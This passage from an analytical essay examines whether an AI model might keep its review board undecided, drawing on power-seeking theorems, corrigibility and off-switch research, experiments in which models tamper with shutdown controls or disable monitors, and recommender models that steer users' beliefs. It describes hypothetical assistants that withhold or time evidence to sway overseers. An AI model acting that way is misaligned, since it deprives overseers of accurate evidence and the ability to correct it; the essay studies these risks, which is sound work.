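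Turner and colleagues also prove that keeping options open tends to be optimal. Suppose that swapping the labels of some states turns every future available after action A into one available after action B, and that B leaves more futures available. Under a further condition about which states the agent can reach in other ways, B is optimal for "most" reward functions.

In the theorem, "most" means that, of all the ways to redistribute any given reward function's rewards among the states, at least as many favor the action with more futures as favor the other. The theorem does not establish how likely a developer is to build an agent with any of these arrangements. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some arrangements may be likelier than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

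### A review board with three states

Turner and colleagues do not discuss overseers' beliefs, but their definitions apply to a simplified model in which a review board is undecided, locked into renewal or locked into suspension. The assistant can leave an undecided board as it is or lock it into either decision in one step, but it can never unlock the board. The reward for each state is drawn independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1.

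With an undecided board, the assistant can reach whichever state has the highest reward and stay there. Its POWER is therefore 3/4, the average of the highest of three random numbers. With a locked board, it gets the reward of the one state it can reach, which averages 1/2.

| State of the board | POWER | Share of goals for which this state is best |
|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 3/4 | 1/3 |
| Locked into renewal | 1/2 | 1/3 |
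| Locked into suspension | 1/2 | 1/3 |

The assistant has the most POWER when the board is undecided, but the optimal policy for two-thirds of goals is to lock the board immediately. For example, the rewards 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 can be assigned to the three states in six ways. A locked state gets the 0.9 in four of these, and the undecided state gets it in the other two.

The theorem about keeping options open does not apply to the choice between leaving the board undecided and locking it. An optimal policy in this model is a fixed rule, so an assistant that leaves the board undecided once will do so forever. Swapping labels cannot turn that single future into the one that locking produces, which is one undecided step followed by a permanent lock.

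Turner and colleagues also prove that agents that maximize their long-run average reward tend not to remain forever in any particular state if they could remain in others instead. They use this to argue that such agents tend to avoid shutdown. In the three-state example, it also implies that agents tend not to leave the board undecided.

The theorem does apply to an earlier choice, in which the assistant can either let the board commit to renewal now or have it start out undecided. A very patient assistant would choose the undecided board for two goals in three, those for which its best state is either suspension or continued indecision. For half of those goals, it would then lock the board into suspension at once. The theorem therefore supports avoiding an accidental commitment to the wrong decision, but not keeping the board undecided.

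These results also differ from premise 3 in who is uncertain. The assistant in the example knows its own reward function, and only an outside observer has to average over the possibilities. If the assistant instead learned its reward function only later, locking the board now would earn it an expected 1/2 per step. Waiting would earn the same until the assistant learned its reward function, and 3/4 per step afterward. The difference of 1/4 per step is the option value Fisher describes. POWER can therefore measure what an uncertain agent would lose by committing early, but that agent waits because it does not know its reward function, not because most reward functions favor waiting.

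### When the board can change its mind

The gap between 3/4 and 1/2 exists only because the locks are permanent. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can reliably move between two states in either direction in one step, the states' POWER differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01.

If the assistant could return a convinced board to the undecided state in one step, the convinced board would have a POWER of about 0.749, compared with 0.75 for an undecided one. An impatient assistant would lose more from the delay, and at γ = 0.5 the convinced board's POWER would be about 0.70. If bringing the board back took 20 steps, the difference would be at most about 0.18 at γ = 0.99.

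An undecided board therefore gives the agent substantially more POWER than a convinced one only if a convinced board is hard to bring back or if delay significantly reduces the agent's reward. The persuasion experiments suggest that convinced people often do not stay convinced, since much of the effect faded within a month or so. But as the effect fades, people move back toward their earlier view, which may be far from the threshold. Reversal may also take effort and credibility, which the three-state example leaves out.

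### Counting goals and counting states

The result that two-thirds of goals favor locking the board depends on treating indecision as a single state. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) illustrates this weakness with an example called Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states. The agent can do things like count sheep there, but it can never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that entering it is optimal for most reward functions.

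Thorstad argues that this leaves two possibilities. Agents might tend to enter Dreamland, in which case designers could prevent resistance to shutdown by offering Dreamland. Or a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are nearly the same and value them similarly, in which case counting states poorly predicts what the agent will do.

The same problem arises with the board. Suppose indecision consists of nine states, one for each whole-number estimate from 16% to 24%, and the assistant can move the board freely among them. An undecided state is then the best of the eleven for nine goals in eleven, or 82%, instead of one in three, although only the description of the board has changed. The three-state example therefore shows that the theorem does not establish the indifference hypothesis, but it is not good evidence against the hypothesis.

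Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about any actual agent by rearranging its goals. A person who values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 would rob her if those values were swapped, but it doesn't follow that the person could easily have turned out that way. For an AI system, rearrangements matter only to the extent that training might have produced them.

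Tarsney defends a more modest claim in reply to earlier criticism by Gallow and Thorstad. If one position lets an agent bring about everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. This way of ranking positions resembles Jones and Ostroy's definition of flexibility. The agent may even accept some loss or risk to reach the position with more options.

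In Model 2, the assistant can obtain suspension with up to 95% probability from a board at 19%, but at most 10% from a board at 2%. It can obtain renewal for certain from either. If the assistant is equally likely to want either decision, knows which it wants and breaks ties at random, it will choose the board at 19% three-quarters of the time. This preference comes entirely from the cases in which it wants suspension.

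Tarsney also proves that no ranking of this kind can cover every pair of positions. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. In the first position, an agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving even odds between the other two. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 60%, leaving 20% for each of the others. An agent that must avoid one outcome prefers the first position, while an agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second. An observer therefore cannot predict an agent's choice without knowing something about its goals.

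These results are most informative when an agent could gain nearly absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. If a rational board is exactly at its threshold and no outside news intervenes, the assistant has that degree of control over one decision. This case is probably the best support that work on instrumental convergence offers for the hypothesis. But if the assistant knows it wants renewal, this control gives it nothing it would not get from a board at 2%.

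### Predictability against later choices

Gallow asks what a perfectly rational agent would do if its desires were random. Gallow gives each complete way the world could turn out a random number for how well it would satisfy the agent. The numbers are independent of one another and have the same average, and each is as likely to fall above that average as below it by any given amount.

In a single decision between two acts, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more acts, it is more likely to choose one with a more predictable outcome. Gallow proves this for normally distributed desires. The value of an unpredictable act is an average over many possible outcomes, so it is seldom extremely good or bad. A predictable act is therefore more likely to be either the best or the worst available. In one example with three acts, the agent chooses the most predictable with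 probability 38% and the other two with probabilities 33% and 29%.

The same method gives a slight bias against leaving the board undecided. Suppose the assistant can convince the board to renew, convince it to suspend, or leave it undecided, in which case outside news is equally likely to settle the matter either way. An assistant with random desires will convince the board to renew about 35% of the time, convince it to suspend about 35% of the time, and leave it undecided about 30% of the time.

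Gallow also finds a bias toward acts that allow more choices later. In one example, an agent can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. It should take today's prize only if it prefers that prize to all the later ones. With five prizes and random desires, that happens 20% of the time, so the agent waits the other 80%.

These biases conflict in the case of the review board, because an undecided board allows more choices later but leaves more to chance. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow said he had no idea which bias would be stronger when a plan offered more choices but was less predictable.

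If desires are normally distributed, how often the assistant waits depends on what it can lock in today. Suppose that waiting would let it push the board toward either decision with an 80% chance of success. If it can lock in only renewal today, it will wait about 65% of the time. If it can lock in either decision today, it will wait only about 46% of the time. The bias toward later choices therefore matters most for an agent that cannot yet get everything it might want.

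These percentages come from treating a renewal locked in today and a renewal won later as separate outcomes with unrelated values. Most agents would presumably value them similarly. An assistant that cared only about the decision, knew which decision it wanted and could lock it in today would have no reason to wait.

Preferring more choices is also different from preferring to protect the ability to choose. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. If the agent's desires are random, it is more likely to play, because playing opens up more possible plans. An assistant with this bias might keep its board undecided even though every vote risked permanent shutdown.

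*Simplifying the environment* (Sotala, 2016) suggests a different reason to prefer predictable overseers. A simpler environment takes less computation to navigate, so agents with many different goals might try to make their surroundings more predictable. A firmly convinced board would be easier to plan around than one whose view a single incident could change. Sotala offers examples instead of a proof, and some have other explanations. People who buy insurance, for instance, may just dislike risk.

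Sotala makes an exception for adversarial situations. Go players who are losing sometimes complicate the game, hoping their opponent will make a mistake. An AI system that handled complexity better than its rivals would have a similar incentive. If an internal safety team were close to persuading the board to suspend the assistant, the assistant might raise new complications to keep the question open. It would do this because it was losing, even if it had always wanted renewal, and would stop once the board firmly favored it. An assistant preserving its options would still have a reason to keep the question open then.

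### Tests on trained models

The theorems describe ideal agents, and trained models may behave differently. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven realistic computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. The shortcuts included taking credits from another team's budget and tampering with shutdown controls. The models took the shortcut in 5.1% of 1,680 runs. Two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none.

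The experiment also varied whether the shortcut was useful. When the rules permitted the shortcut, models took it 7.6 percentage points less often if it would not help with the task. Blocking the official procedure raised the number of shortcuts from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210, but telling models that the stakes were critical made no difference. This is evidence that usefulness affects what models do, as the indifference hypothesis requires, but not that models value flexibility, because the shortcuts helped with a task the models already knew.

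Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, found similarly low rates of power-seeking when they put seven models in charge of a simulated Linux system. They looked for actions beyond what the tasks required, such as a model adding its own login key to the administrator account or installing hidden monitoring. Over 2,800 tasks, their corrected estimates ranged from zero to about 5% per model. Their method detected power-seeking every time they explicitly prompted models to seek power, so the low rates probably do not come from an insensitive test. They found that resistance to changes in goals was a more pronounced problem than power-seeking.

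More training does not necessarily make instrumental behavior more common. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, at 16 points in its training, using 76 scenarios about behavior such as evading shutdown, making copies of itself and hiding unwanted actions. The share of answers with instrumental reasoning was 25.0% after training on example answers and 38.2% after training on preferences between answers. It peaked at 46.1% early in reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions, then fell to 11.8% by the end.

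The peak is less certain than the final drop because two AI judges agreed on only 55% of answers at the peak, compared with 88% at the end. The result is also specific to one small model and its training, although a larger version showed a drop from 35.5% to 22.4% between the first and last of these stages. Reinforcement learning on math and coding problems may give a model little reason to plan far ahead, so training on long projects could have a different effect.

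None of these three experiments measured whether a model kept an overseer's decision open. A closer test would let agents accept a small penalty to postpone a binding vote, with some learning their task before the vote and others only afterward. If those that learned later accepted the penalty more often, that would be evidence that they valued the option. To test the indifference hypothesis itself, the experimenters could let agents postpone the vote only by submitting a report that cast unwarranted doubt on their own work.

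## Whether keeping an overseer undecided is compatible with corrigibility

If an assistant kept its review board undecided, the board could still suspend it at any vote, and the assistant might obey every order the board gave. It could seem more corrigible than an assistant that had talked the board into trusting it. Whether it is corrigible depends on whether the standard requires only a working off switch or also covers what overseers believe.

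### The conditions

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, introduced the notion and set four conditions. A corrigible agent must:

1. tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off
2. not attempt to manipulate or deceive them
3. tend to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons if they break, or at least tell the programmers
4. preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates other agents.

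An assistant could keep the board undecided while meeting every condition except the ban on manipulation and deception. If it never lied, whether it broke that ban would depend on what counts as manipulation, which the paper does not define.

Soares and colleagues then study a narrower problem, an agent with a shutdown button. The agent must shut down when someone presses the button, and it must have no incentive to cause or prevent a press. Any agents it builds must also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, the original agent should pursue its normal goal. This shorter list has no general rule against manipulation. Holding a board at 19% might meet these requirements, since it neither causes nor prevents a suspension. But wanting to keep both decisions within reach would violate the rule on incentives, because an assistant with that motive expects to cause a suspension in some circumstances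 and prevent one in others.

Later work often keeps only the shorter list or something like it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) leaves manipulation outside its scope. It also drops the rule against causing shutdown, since people may want an agent to encourage shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. An assistant that raised false doubts about itself to get suspended would then break none of the remaining rules.

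Soares and colleagues argue that adding a penalty for manipulation would not solve the problem. The agent would still want to change its programmers' beliefs, so the penalty would only encourage it to look for methods that the definition of manipulation missed. Choosing when to run an honest test could easily be one of them. They compare the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. They would rather build an agent that never has the incentive to manipulate.

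### Indifferent agents and indifferent overseers

Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes one attempt to remove the incentive by combining two utility functions with a switch that changes which one the agent pursues. The agent should want to keep the switch working, but should not want to prevent people from pressing it or to cause them to press it. The name is confusing here because it refers to the agent's indifference, while the overseer may have a very firm opinion.

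The simplest version rewards the agent for shutting down. Suppose the agent expects 10 units from continuing to run, and someone has a 50% chance of pressing the shutdown button. By giving up 1 unit of work, the agent could manipulate people to lower that chance to 20% or raise it to 80%.

- If shutting down earns it 4, preventing a press raises its expected total from 7 to 8.
- If shutting down earns it 20, causing a press raises its expected total from 15 to 17.8.
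- If shutting down earns it 10, neither kind of manipulation is worth the cost.

Soares and colleagues prove the general result that an agent has a reason to prevent shutdown if its reward for being shut down is too low, and a reason to cause shutdown if that reward is too high.

An agent that is always indifferent between the two decisions has no incentive to have an overseer it can sway, because premise 3 of the indifference hypothesis fails. But being indifferent only on average does not remove that incentive. Suppose shutting down is always worth 10 to the assistant, while continuing is equally likely to be worth 0 or 20. Both decisions are worth 10 on average, so the assistant starts out indifferent. If it can learn which value continuing has and then get the decision it prefers, it can expect 15. It would therefore give up as much as 5 units to have a board that it could sway either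 way.

Utility indifference also gives the agent no reason to inform the board or help it decide well, because the agent is indifferent to which decision the board makes.

### Why an uncertain agent wants an informed overseer

*The Off-Switch Game* describes an agent that does have a reason to inform the overseer. A robot can take an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a human decide. It wants to maximize U, the action's value to the human, but only the human knows U. Switching off is worth 0. A rational human allows the action only if U is positive, so the robot's gain from deferring is

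E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

If U is equally likely to be +1 or −1, the robot can expect to gain 0.5 by deferring rather than acting alone. If +1 has a probability of 0.9, the robot can expect 0.9 by deferring and 0.8 by acting alone, so the gain is only 0.1. If the robot is certain of U, it gains nothing by deferring.

This is an option value of the same form as Fisher's, but the robot learns only through the human's choice. If the human pressed the switch at random, deferring could never be better than the best choice the robot could make alone. The robot therefore benefits from a human who knows as much as possible about U, while the agent in the indifference hypothesis benefits from a human whose decision it can influence.

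An assistant that shared the board's aims would welcome an audit that revealed the truth to a board at 19%. An agent that was equally likely to want either decision would not, because, as in Model 2, the audit would nearly halve its chance of getting its way. Until decisive evidence becomes available, though, the two might look alike, because both keep the board open to new evidence.

An agent that relies on its overseer's judgment also has a reason to avoid near indifference, because people make more mistakes when two options seem almost equally good. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, model a person who chooses almost at random in such cases. *The Off-Switch Game* uses a similar rule. The probability of allowing an action with utility U is 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), and a larger β means more mistakes.

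Suppose the review board followed this rule, with β at 0.1 and U as the difference in expected loss between suspending and renewing. With an estimate of 2%, the board would almost always renew, but at 19% it would renew only 62% of the time. It would also be harder to steer, because to be 99% sure of a suspension, the assistant would have to raise the board's estimate to about 29%, well past the 20% threshold.

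### Overseers who make mistakes

The robot's reason to defer weakens if the human often chooses wrongly. *The Off-Switch Game* gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) gives a general formula for this. Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability 0.9 and −1 otherwise, and the human is right with probability r. Deferring is then worth r − 0.1 and acting alone is worth 0.8, so the robot should defer only if the human is right more than 90% of the time. If +1 and −1 are equally likely, it should defer only if the human is right more than half the time. In both cases, the human must be right more often than the robot's best guess.

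A robot that is certain of U gains nothing by deferring to a perfect human and loses by deferring to an imperfect one. Clark argues from a similar premise that human override is a disadvantage for any agent with a settled goal, but the argument does not apply to an agent that expects people to catch its mistakes.

Clark also argues that giving a settled agent a benevolent goal would not solve the problem. A goal that depends on human welfare rules out destroying humanity, but it may still allow the agent to capture the few people with a veto by degrading what they can see. Suppose ten people oversee a system that serves a million. On Clark's simplest assumptions, capture that destroyed all ten overseers' welfare would reduce total welfare by 0.001%. Capture would be worthwhile for the agent if it recovered more than that share of the goal. The argument fails if the goal treats autonomy as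 an absolute constraint, or if capturing the overseers makes the whole population worse off.

An agent settled on continuing would normally entrench its overseers' support instead of keeping them undecided. But an agent can have a settled goal without one decision always serving it best. The assistant with experiments to finish may want renewal in March and suspension in December. It would then have Clark's reason to manage the board, and a further reason to keep the board open to changing its decision.

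It is unclear how many current models resist oversight. Thorstad discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which the three most capable of 13 models resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs while solving math problems. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply. Thorstad concludes that people should make shutdown requests clear, but that Schlatter's experiment is weak evidence that models would resist clear requests.

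### Overseers who see only part of the situation

An agent may also know things that its overseer does not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues) shows that, in that case, an assistant with exactly the human's goals may do better by sometimes acting without asking.

In the paper's main example, an assistant writes code to delete files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version the code suits. Each combination is equally likely.

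| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human's best policy is to allow the code only on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. Their average payoff rises to 1.75 if the assistant asks only about code for version 2.0 and runs code for version 1.0 without asking, since a mistake there does little harm.

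Giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, when the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the assistant always asks. When the human sees the whole number, the assistant asks about only one of its two types of code, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33.

Neither result is a reason to keep the human ignorant. Garber and colleagues prove that if the assistant can tell the human everything it has seen, always deferring to the human is among the best policies. In the main example, the human would then allow the code to run only when it was compatible with the computer, and the average payoff would rise to 2.

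Some helpful assistants have a reason to hide information. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld et al., 2025) defines an interfering action as one that gives the human less information than another action with otherwise identical effects. The paper finds three reasons for an assistant that shares the human's goals to interfere. The assistant may need to communicate something it cannot say directly, for example by hiding software versions it knows will not work. It may disguise one choice as another to learn what the human prefers. Or it may simplify a decision for someone who makes mistakes.

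Their example of simplifying is a choice between two settings for a computer command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A person who reads the manual learns which setting is better and by how much, while a person who reads a short summary learns only which is better. A perfect reasoner would choose correctly with either. If β is 1, a person who makes more mistakes when the options seem close in value gets an expected value of 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual.

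The summary helps by making the choice clearer. Half the time, the person using the manual faces a gap of only 1, but with the summary the expected gap is always 4. An assistant that simplified the review board's decision for this reason would be trying to move the board away from near indifference, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

Emmons and colleagues call this behavior interference instead of deception because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still hold well-calibrated beliefs, only with more uncertainty. The board could also be well calibrated. Among the assistants to which it assigns a 19% chance of serious faults, about 19% might have them, even if every assistant had avoided tests that would have settled the matter. Good calibration therefore does not show that the board has the evidence it should have.

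### Three hard cases for the review board

Suppose three assistants all obey the board's orders and make no false statements.

- The first holds back its test results until it knows which decision it wants, then releases the ones that favor it.
- The second could run a decisive test but does not, because the result would end the board's indecision.
- The third reports the evidence on both sides and leaves the board at 19%, because that is where the evidence points.

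The third assistant is corrigible by any of these standards. The first two break the original ban on manipulation if the ban covers the selective use of true evidence. The ban probably should cover it, since Soares and colleagues want to remove the incentive to manage programmers' beliefs, not just the incentive to lie. By the same reasoning, a drug company that avoids informative trials to delay a recall would be manipulating its regulator.

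*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes a design that the first two assistants could satisfy. The design gives an agent five separate scores, weighted so that earlier ones take priority. In order, they reward waiting for approval, keeping the off switch available, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. Nayebi's definition of corrigibility follows the shorter list, so it forbids an agent from seeking its own shutdown but has no general ban on manipulation.

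The truthfulness score measures only whether every message the agent sends is true, so an agent can get a perfect score by sending no messages or by sending a true message late. For agents that act over many steps, Nayebi adds a rule against making the expected loss of human control greater than it would be if the agent did nothing. An assistant that declines to run a test automatically satisfies this rule, because declining counts as doing nothing.

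Nayebi also proves that people benefit from the design if they are vigilant, meaning that they shut the agent down whenever their information favors it. A board at 19% that renews access is vigilant in this sense, even if a test the assistant never ran would have revealed a fault.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) comes closer to removing the motive. Hudson counts a goal as corrigible if the agent would act the same way even if its goal were certain to survive every update, including shutdown, sent through official channels. An assistant that delays evidence to escape retraining fails this test, because it would have no reason to delay if retraining could not change its goal.

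The transformation turns almost any goal into a corrigible one in two steps. It first lets the agent refuse updates without penalty. It then sets the reward for each action to what the action would be worth if the agent refused all updates, plus a small bonus for accepting them. Suppose an assistant that refuses updates would get 10 from running experiments, but only 9 if it swayed the board first. Under the transformed goal, it gets 10 plus the bonus if it runs experiments and accepts updates, but only 9 plus the bonus if it sways the board first. The assistant would also have no reason to seek suspension to escape retraining, since its reward is already calculated as if it could refuse.

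Hudson notes that the transformation does not strictly discourage an agent from preventing updates when it loses nothing by doing so, and it may lose nothing by staying silent. Hudson also relies on the original goal to give the agent a reason to keep people informed, so the second assistant would lose its motive to avoid the decisive test but would not gain a motive to run it. The transformation also covers only updates to the agent, so an assistant could still benefit from a board that was undecided about something else, such as which experiments to fund.

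Hudson tested the idea by describing the transformed goal to three language models in a prompt. The models had coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When they knew how to disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time with the ordinary goal and 1% of the time with the transformed goal. They still cheated in about 92% of cases with the transformed goal. This is good evidence that the transformation can stop models from evading an overseer's decision, but the experiment did not test whether they would volunteer evidence that the overseer lacked.

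### A test based on the agent's stake

A ban on manipulation would cover the first two assistants if someone could define manipulation precisely. Byrnes, in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, doubts that anyone can. In everyday thinking, if Bob lies to someone about what a button does and they press it, Bob's free will is the real cause. Byrnes argues that this idea of free will does not match how minds work, and that it makes less sense the better an AI can predict people. Whether people call influence "counsel" or "manipulation" also tends to depend on whether they like it.

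Max Harms proposed, as a stopgap, comparing a person's values after dealing with an AI to the values they would have had if the AI had done nothing. Byrnes, who reviews the proposal, objects that even plain facts can change what people want. A similar comparison of the board's beliefs would give the wrong answers in the hard cases. The assistant that avoided the decisive test would pass, while the honest one would fail if its balanced report had raised the board's estimate from 5% to 19%.

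A better criterion is whether the overseer would hold the same belief if the agent had no stake in later decisions. The comparison is with an assistant that has the same evidence, abilities and job of informing the board, but neither gains nor loses from any vote. If the board would have reached a different belief with that assistant, the real assistant's stake has distorted the board's view.

The assistant that delays test results fails, because one with no stake would report them as they arrived. Whether an assistant may skip the decisive test depends on the test's price and on how undecided the board is. At a price of 0.1, an assistant with no stake would run the test for a board at 19% but could reasonably skip it for a board at 2%. The assistant that reports balanced evidence passes, and so does one that offers a short summary because the board would misread a long manual.

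The laboratory could approximate this comparison by giving the same evidence to two copies of the assistant, one of which believes that the vote concerns a different system. If readers of the two reports reached different estimates, the assistant's stake in the vote would probably be the cause. The comparison would be less reliable if the assistant also cared what happened to other AI systems.

Byrnes considers a similar idea, an AI that provides information but has no interest in what people end up wanting, and rejects it because such an AI would be bad at explaining anything new and difficult. Byrnes would prefer an AI like a disagreeable expert, who notices when people are confused and works hard to correct them. The criterion allows this, because it rules out caring how the board votes but not caring whether the board is accurate. Byrnes argues that beliefs and desires are entangled,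 which would make that distinction hard to draw. The distinction is clearer when the question is whether an assistant has a serious fault, because that question has a correct answer.

The line is much less clear for the board's threshold, which depends on how bad the board considers each kind of error. Suppose the board's estimate is 5% and the assistant wants it to be undecided. The assistant could argue that a fault left running would be 19 times as bad as a needless suspension, instead of four times. If the board agreed, its threshold would fall from 20% to 5%, and it would be indifferent without having changed its estimate. A criterion that covers only beliefs about faults would miss this. The board could guard against it by fixing its threshold before hearing from the assistant.

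## What recommender systems do to users' beliefs and preferences

Recommender systems are programs that choose which posts, videos or articles people see on platforms such as Facebook, YouTube and X. Many are designed to maximize engagement, measured by clicks, viewing time and other kinds of use. They have influenced a great many people for years, so they are a good place to look for software that keeps people undecided. In the models that follow, the platform corresponds to the agent and the user to the overseer.

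### Keeping a user waiting for an answer

In *Engagement Maximization*, Hébert and Zhong (2022) model a platform that profits from a user's attention. The user needs information for a decision and wants it quickly. She can leave the platform and act at any moment. The platform's profit depends only on how much attention she gives it before she leaves, not on what she decides.

In their example, the user must choose left or right and considers each equally likely to be correct. The correct choice is worth 1, the wrong one costs her 1, and each unit of time costs her 2. Most of the platform's content is irrelevant to her choice, but occasionally an item points left or right. She can absorb information only at a limited rate, so the platform must choose between frequent weak signals and rare strong ones. If a signal is right with probability p, her average wait for it is

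ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

Her expected gain from using the platform is 2p − 1, minus twice that wait.

| Chance that the signal is right | Average wait | User's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| 91.6% | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| 92.4% | 0.42 | 0 |

A user who controlled the content would choose the first row. In the second row, which is Hébert and Zhong's example, the platform makes her wait more than three times as long, but she is still slightly better off than if she had never visited. The third row, calculated from the same formula, is the best the platform can do, because she would leave if the signal were any rarer. The platform therefore takes the whole surplus, like the drug company that delays a recall, and she gains nothing from being free to leave at any time.

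The user's belief stays at exactly 50% until a signal arrives, then jumps to 92% in one direction. She is as undecided as possible for the whole visit but ends it much more certain than she would have chosen to be. The extra certainty makes the long wait acceptable to her. Hébert and Zhong compare this to users going down "rabbit holes".

More generally, they prove that the platform's best plan uses at most two kinds of signal. "Decisive" signals end the visit. "Suspensive" signals leave the user at least as uncertain as she was at the start, so she has at least as much to gain from further content. In the example, a user who starts with a 40% belief in "right" can move only between 40% and 60% before the decisive signal. If she drifted to 35%, the content would no longer be worth her time. A user who arrives more than 73% sure of either answer leaves at once, whatever the platform offers.

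These results depend on the platform being able to change a belief suddenly. If there are only two possibilities and beliefs can change only gradually, the user's belief must pass 73%, where she leaves, before it can reach 92%. The platform can then do no better than to give her the information she would have chosen, and she keeps the whole surplus.

Like a board that can wait, a user can be indifferent about when to act without being indifferent about what to do. For example, a user who starts at 40% clearly favors left but is only just willing to stay.

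### Patience and disagreement

Saeedi, Shen and Shourideh (2024), in *Getting the Agent to Wait*, remove the limit on how fast the user can learn and let both the platform and the user discount the future. In their main model, the user always leaves knowing the truth. The user's beliefs before then depend on which of them is more patient.

Suppose that the user's decision is worth 1 if she knows the answer and 0.5 if she is 50% sure of it, and that she discounts the future at 10% a week. If the platform is more patient than she is, it reveals the answer at a random time, with roughly a 10% chance each week, so she waits ten weeks on average. If the platform is less patient, it reveals nothing for 6.9 weeks and then gives the full answer. In both cases she is only just willing to wait.

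The difference matters more for a user who starts at 70%. An impatient platform leaves her there until it reveals the answer. A patient platform first releases only news that would confirm the likelier answer. If no such news comes, she grows less sure until she reaches 50%, and the platform then keeps her there by making news of either answer equally likely. It does this because an undecided user gains most from the answer, so she will wait longest for it.

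Among models of attention, this one comes closest to the indifference hypothesis, because the platform deliberately moves a user from a fairly firm belief to maximal uncertainty. But it would do so even if its goals could not change. It also sometimes fails to keep her there, because the confirming news may arrive first and settle the question.

The resting point moves away from 50% if the platform and the user start with different beliefs. Suppose the user thinks there is a 50% chance that the answer is yes, while a platform that does not discount the future thinks there is a 71% chance. Suppose also that the value of her decision rises with the square of the distance of her belief from 50%. By Saeedi and colleagues' formula, the platform will release only news that the answer is no until her belief in yes has risen to 60%, and will hold her there. The platform expects to lose few users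 by promising to report a "no" because it considers one unlikely, while the user values the promise more because she considers a "no" more likely than the platform does.

Saeedi and colleagues call this "catering to the bias", because the user first gets news about the answer she finds more plausible than the platform does. They connect it to a Facebook experiment by Levy (2021), in which Facebook's algorithm was less likely to show people posts from outlets that opposed their views, even when they had subscribed to those outlets. That finding fits the model, but an algorithm that only predicted clicks might do the same.

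A platform has less control when it must show everyone the same content. If two users start with different beliefs, the platform may not be able to keep both as uncertain as it would like, and it has to release information faster to stop them from leaving. An assistant that sent one report to every member of a review board would have a similar problem if the members started with different estimates.

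### Why a platform does not mix attention with persuasion

Some information providers care about what the decision-maker chooses as well as how long she takes. A law firm, for example, may charge by the hour and also take a fee for winning. Koh and Sanguanmoo study this case with two possible truths and two actions, where the provider always prefers the same action and its payoff is the value of the action plus the value of the time. They prove that one of two plans is always best. The provider can focus on holding the decision-maker's attention, so that she stops only when she knows the truth, or it can stay silent until a fixed date and then persuade her once.

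The prosecutor and the judge illustrate the conflict. Suppose the judge values a correct verdict at 1 and an hour of her time at 0.05, and the prosecutor values a conviction at 1. A full investigation would raise the judge's chance of being right from 70% to 100%, so she would wait up to six hours for it. For each hour the prosecutor keeps her waiting, the investigation must be 5 percentage points more accurate, so it must incriminate five fewer innocent people per 100 defendants. The conviction rate therefore falls from 60% with no wait to 30% with a six-hour wait.

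The prosecutor's best strategy is to take all six hours and reveal the truth if an hour of the judge's attention is worth more than 0.05 to the prosecutor, and to persuade her immediately if it is worth less. When the value of time is not proportional to its length, the provider may persuade later, but still only once.

The proof covers only an agent whose preferred action stays fixed. It shows that such an agent faces a tradeoff between keeping the decision-maker undecided for longer and getting the decision it wants. She will wait only for information that is useful to her, and such information limits how often she can be led to the wrong action.

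### Recommenders that change what people like

In models of attention, users have a fixed question and leave when they have the answer. People who scroll through entertainment may have no such question, and what they see may change what they like. A recommender that plans ahead could then gain by changing its users' tastes.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tested this in a simulation in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). Each simulated user's taste was a direction on a circle, and most users started near 130 degrees. At every step, the recommender offered a selection of items, the user chose one, and the user's taste moved toward whatever seemed likely to be satisfying given the items on offer. Users whose tastes were near 80 or 270 degrees chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement from them.

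One recommender maximized immediate engagement. Another used reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, to maximize engagement over the whole interaction. The second moved users' tastes far from their original ones and made them similar to one another. A third also used reinforcement learning, but it was rewarded for choosing items that users would have liked with their original tastes, or with the tastes they would have developed from seeing random items.

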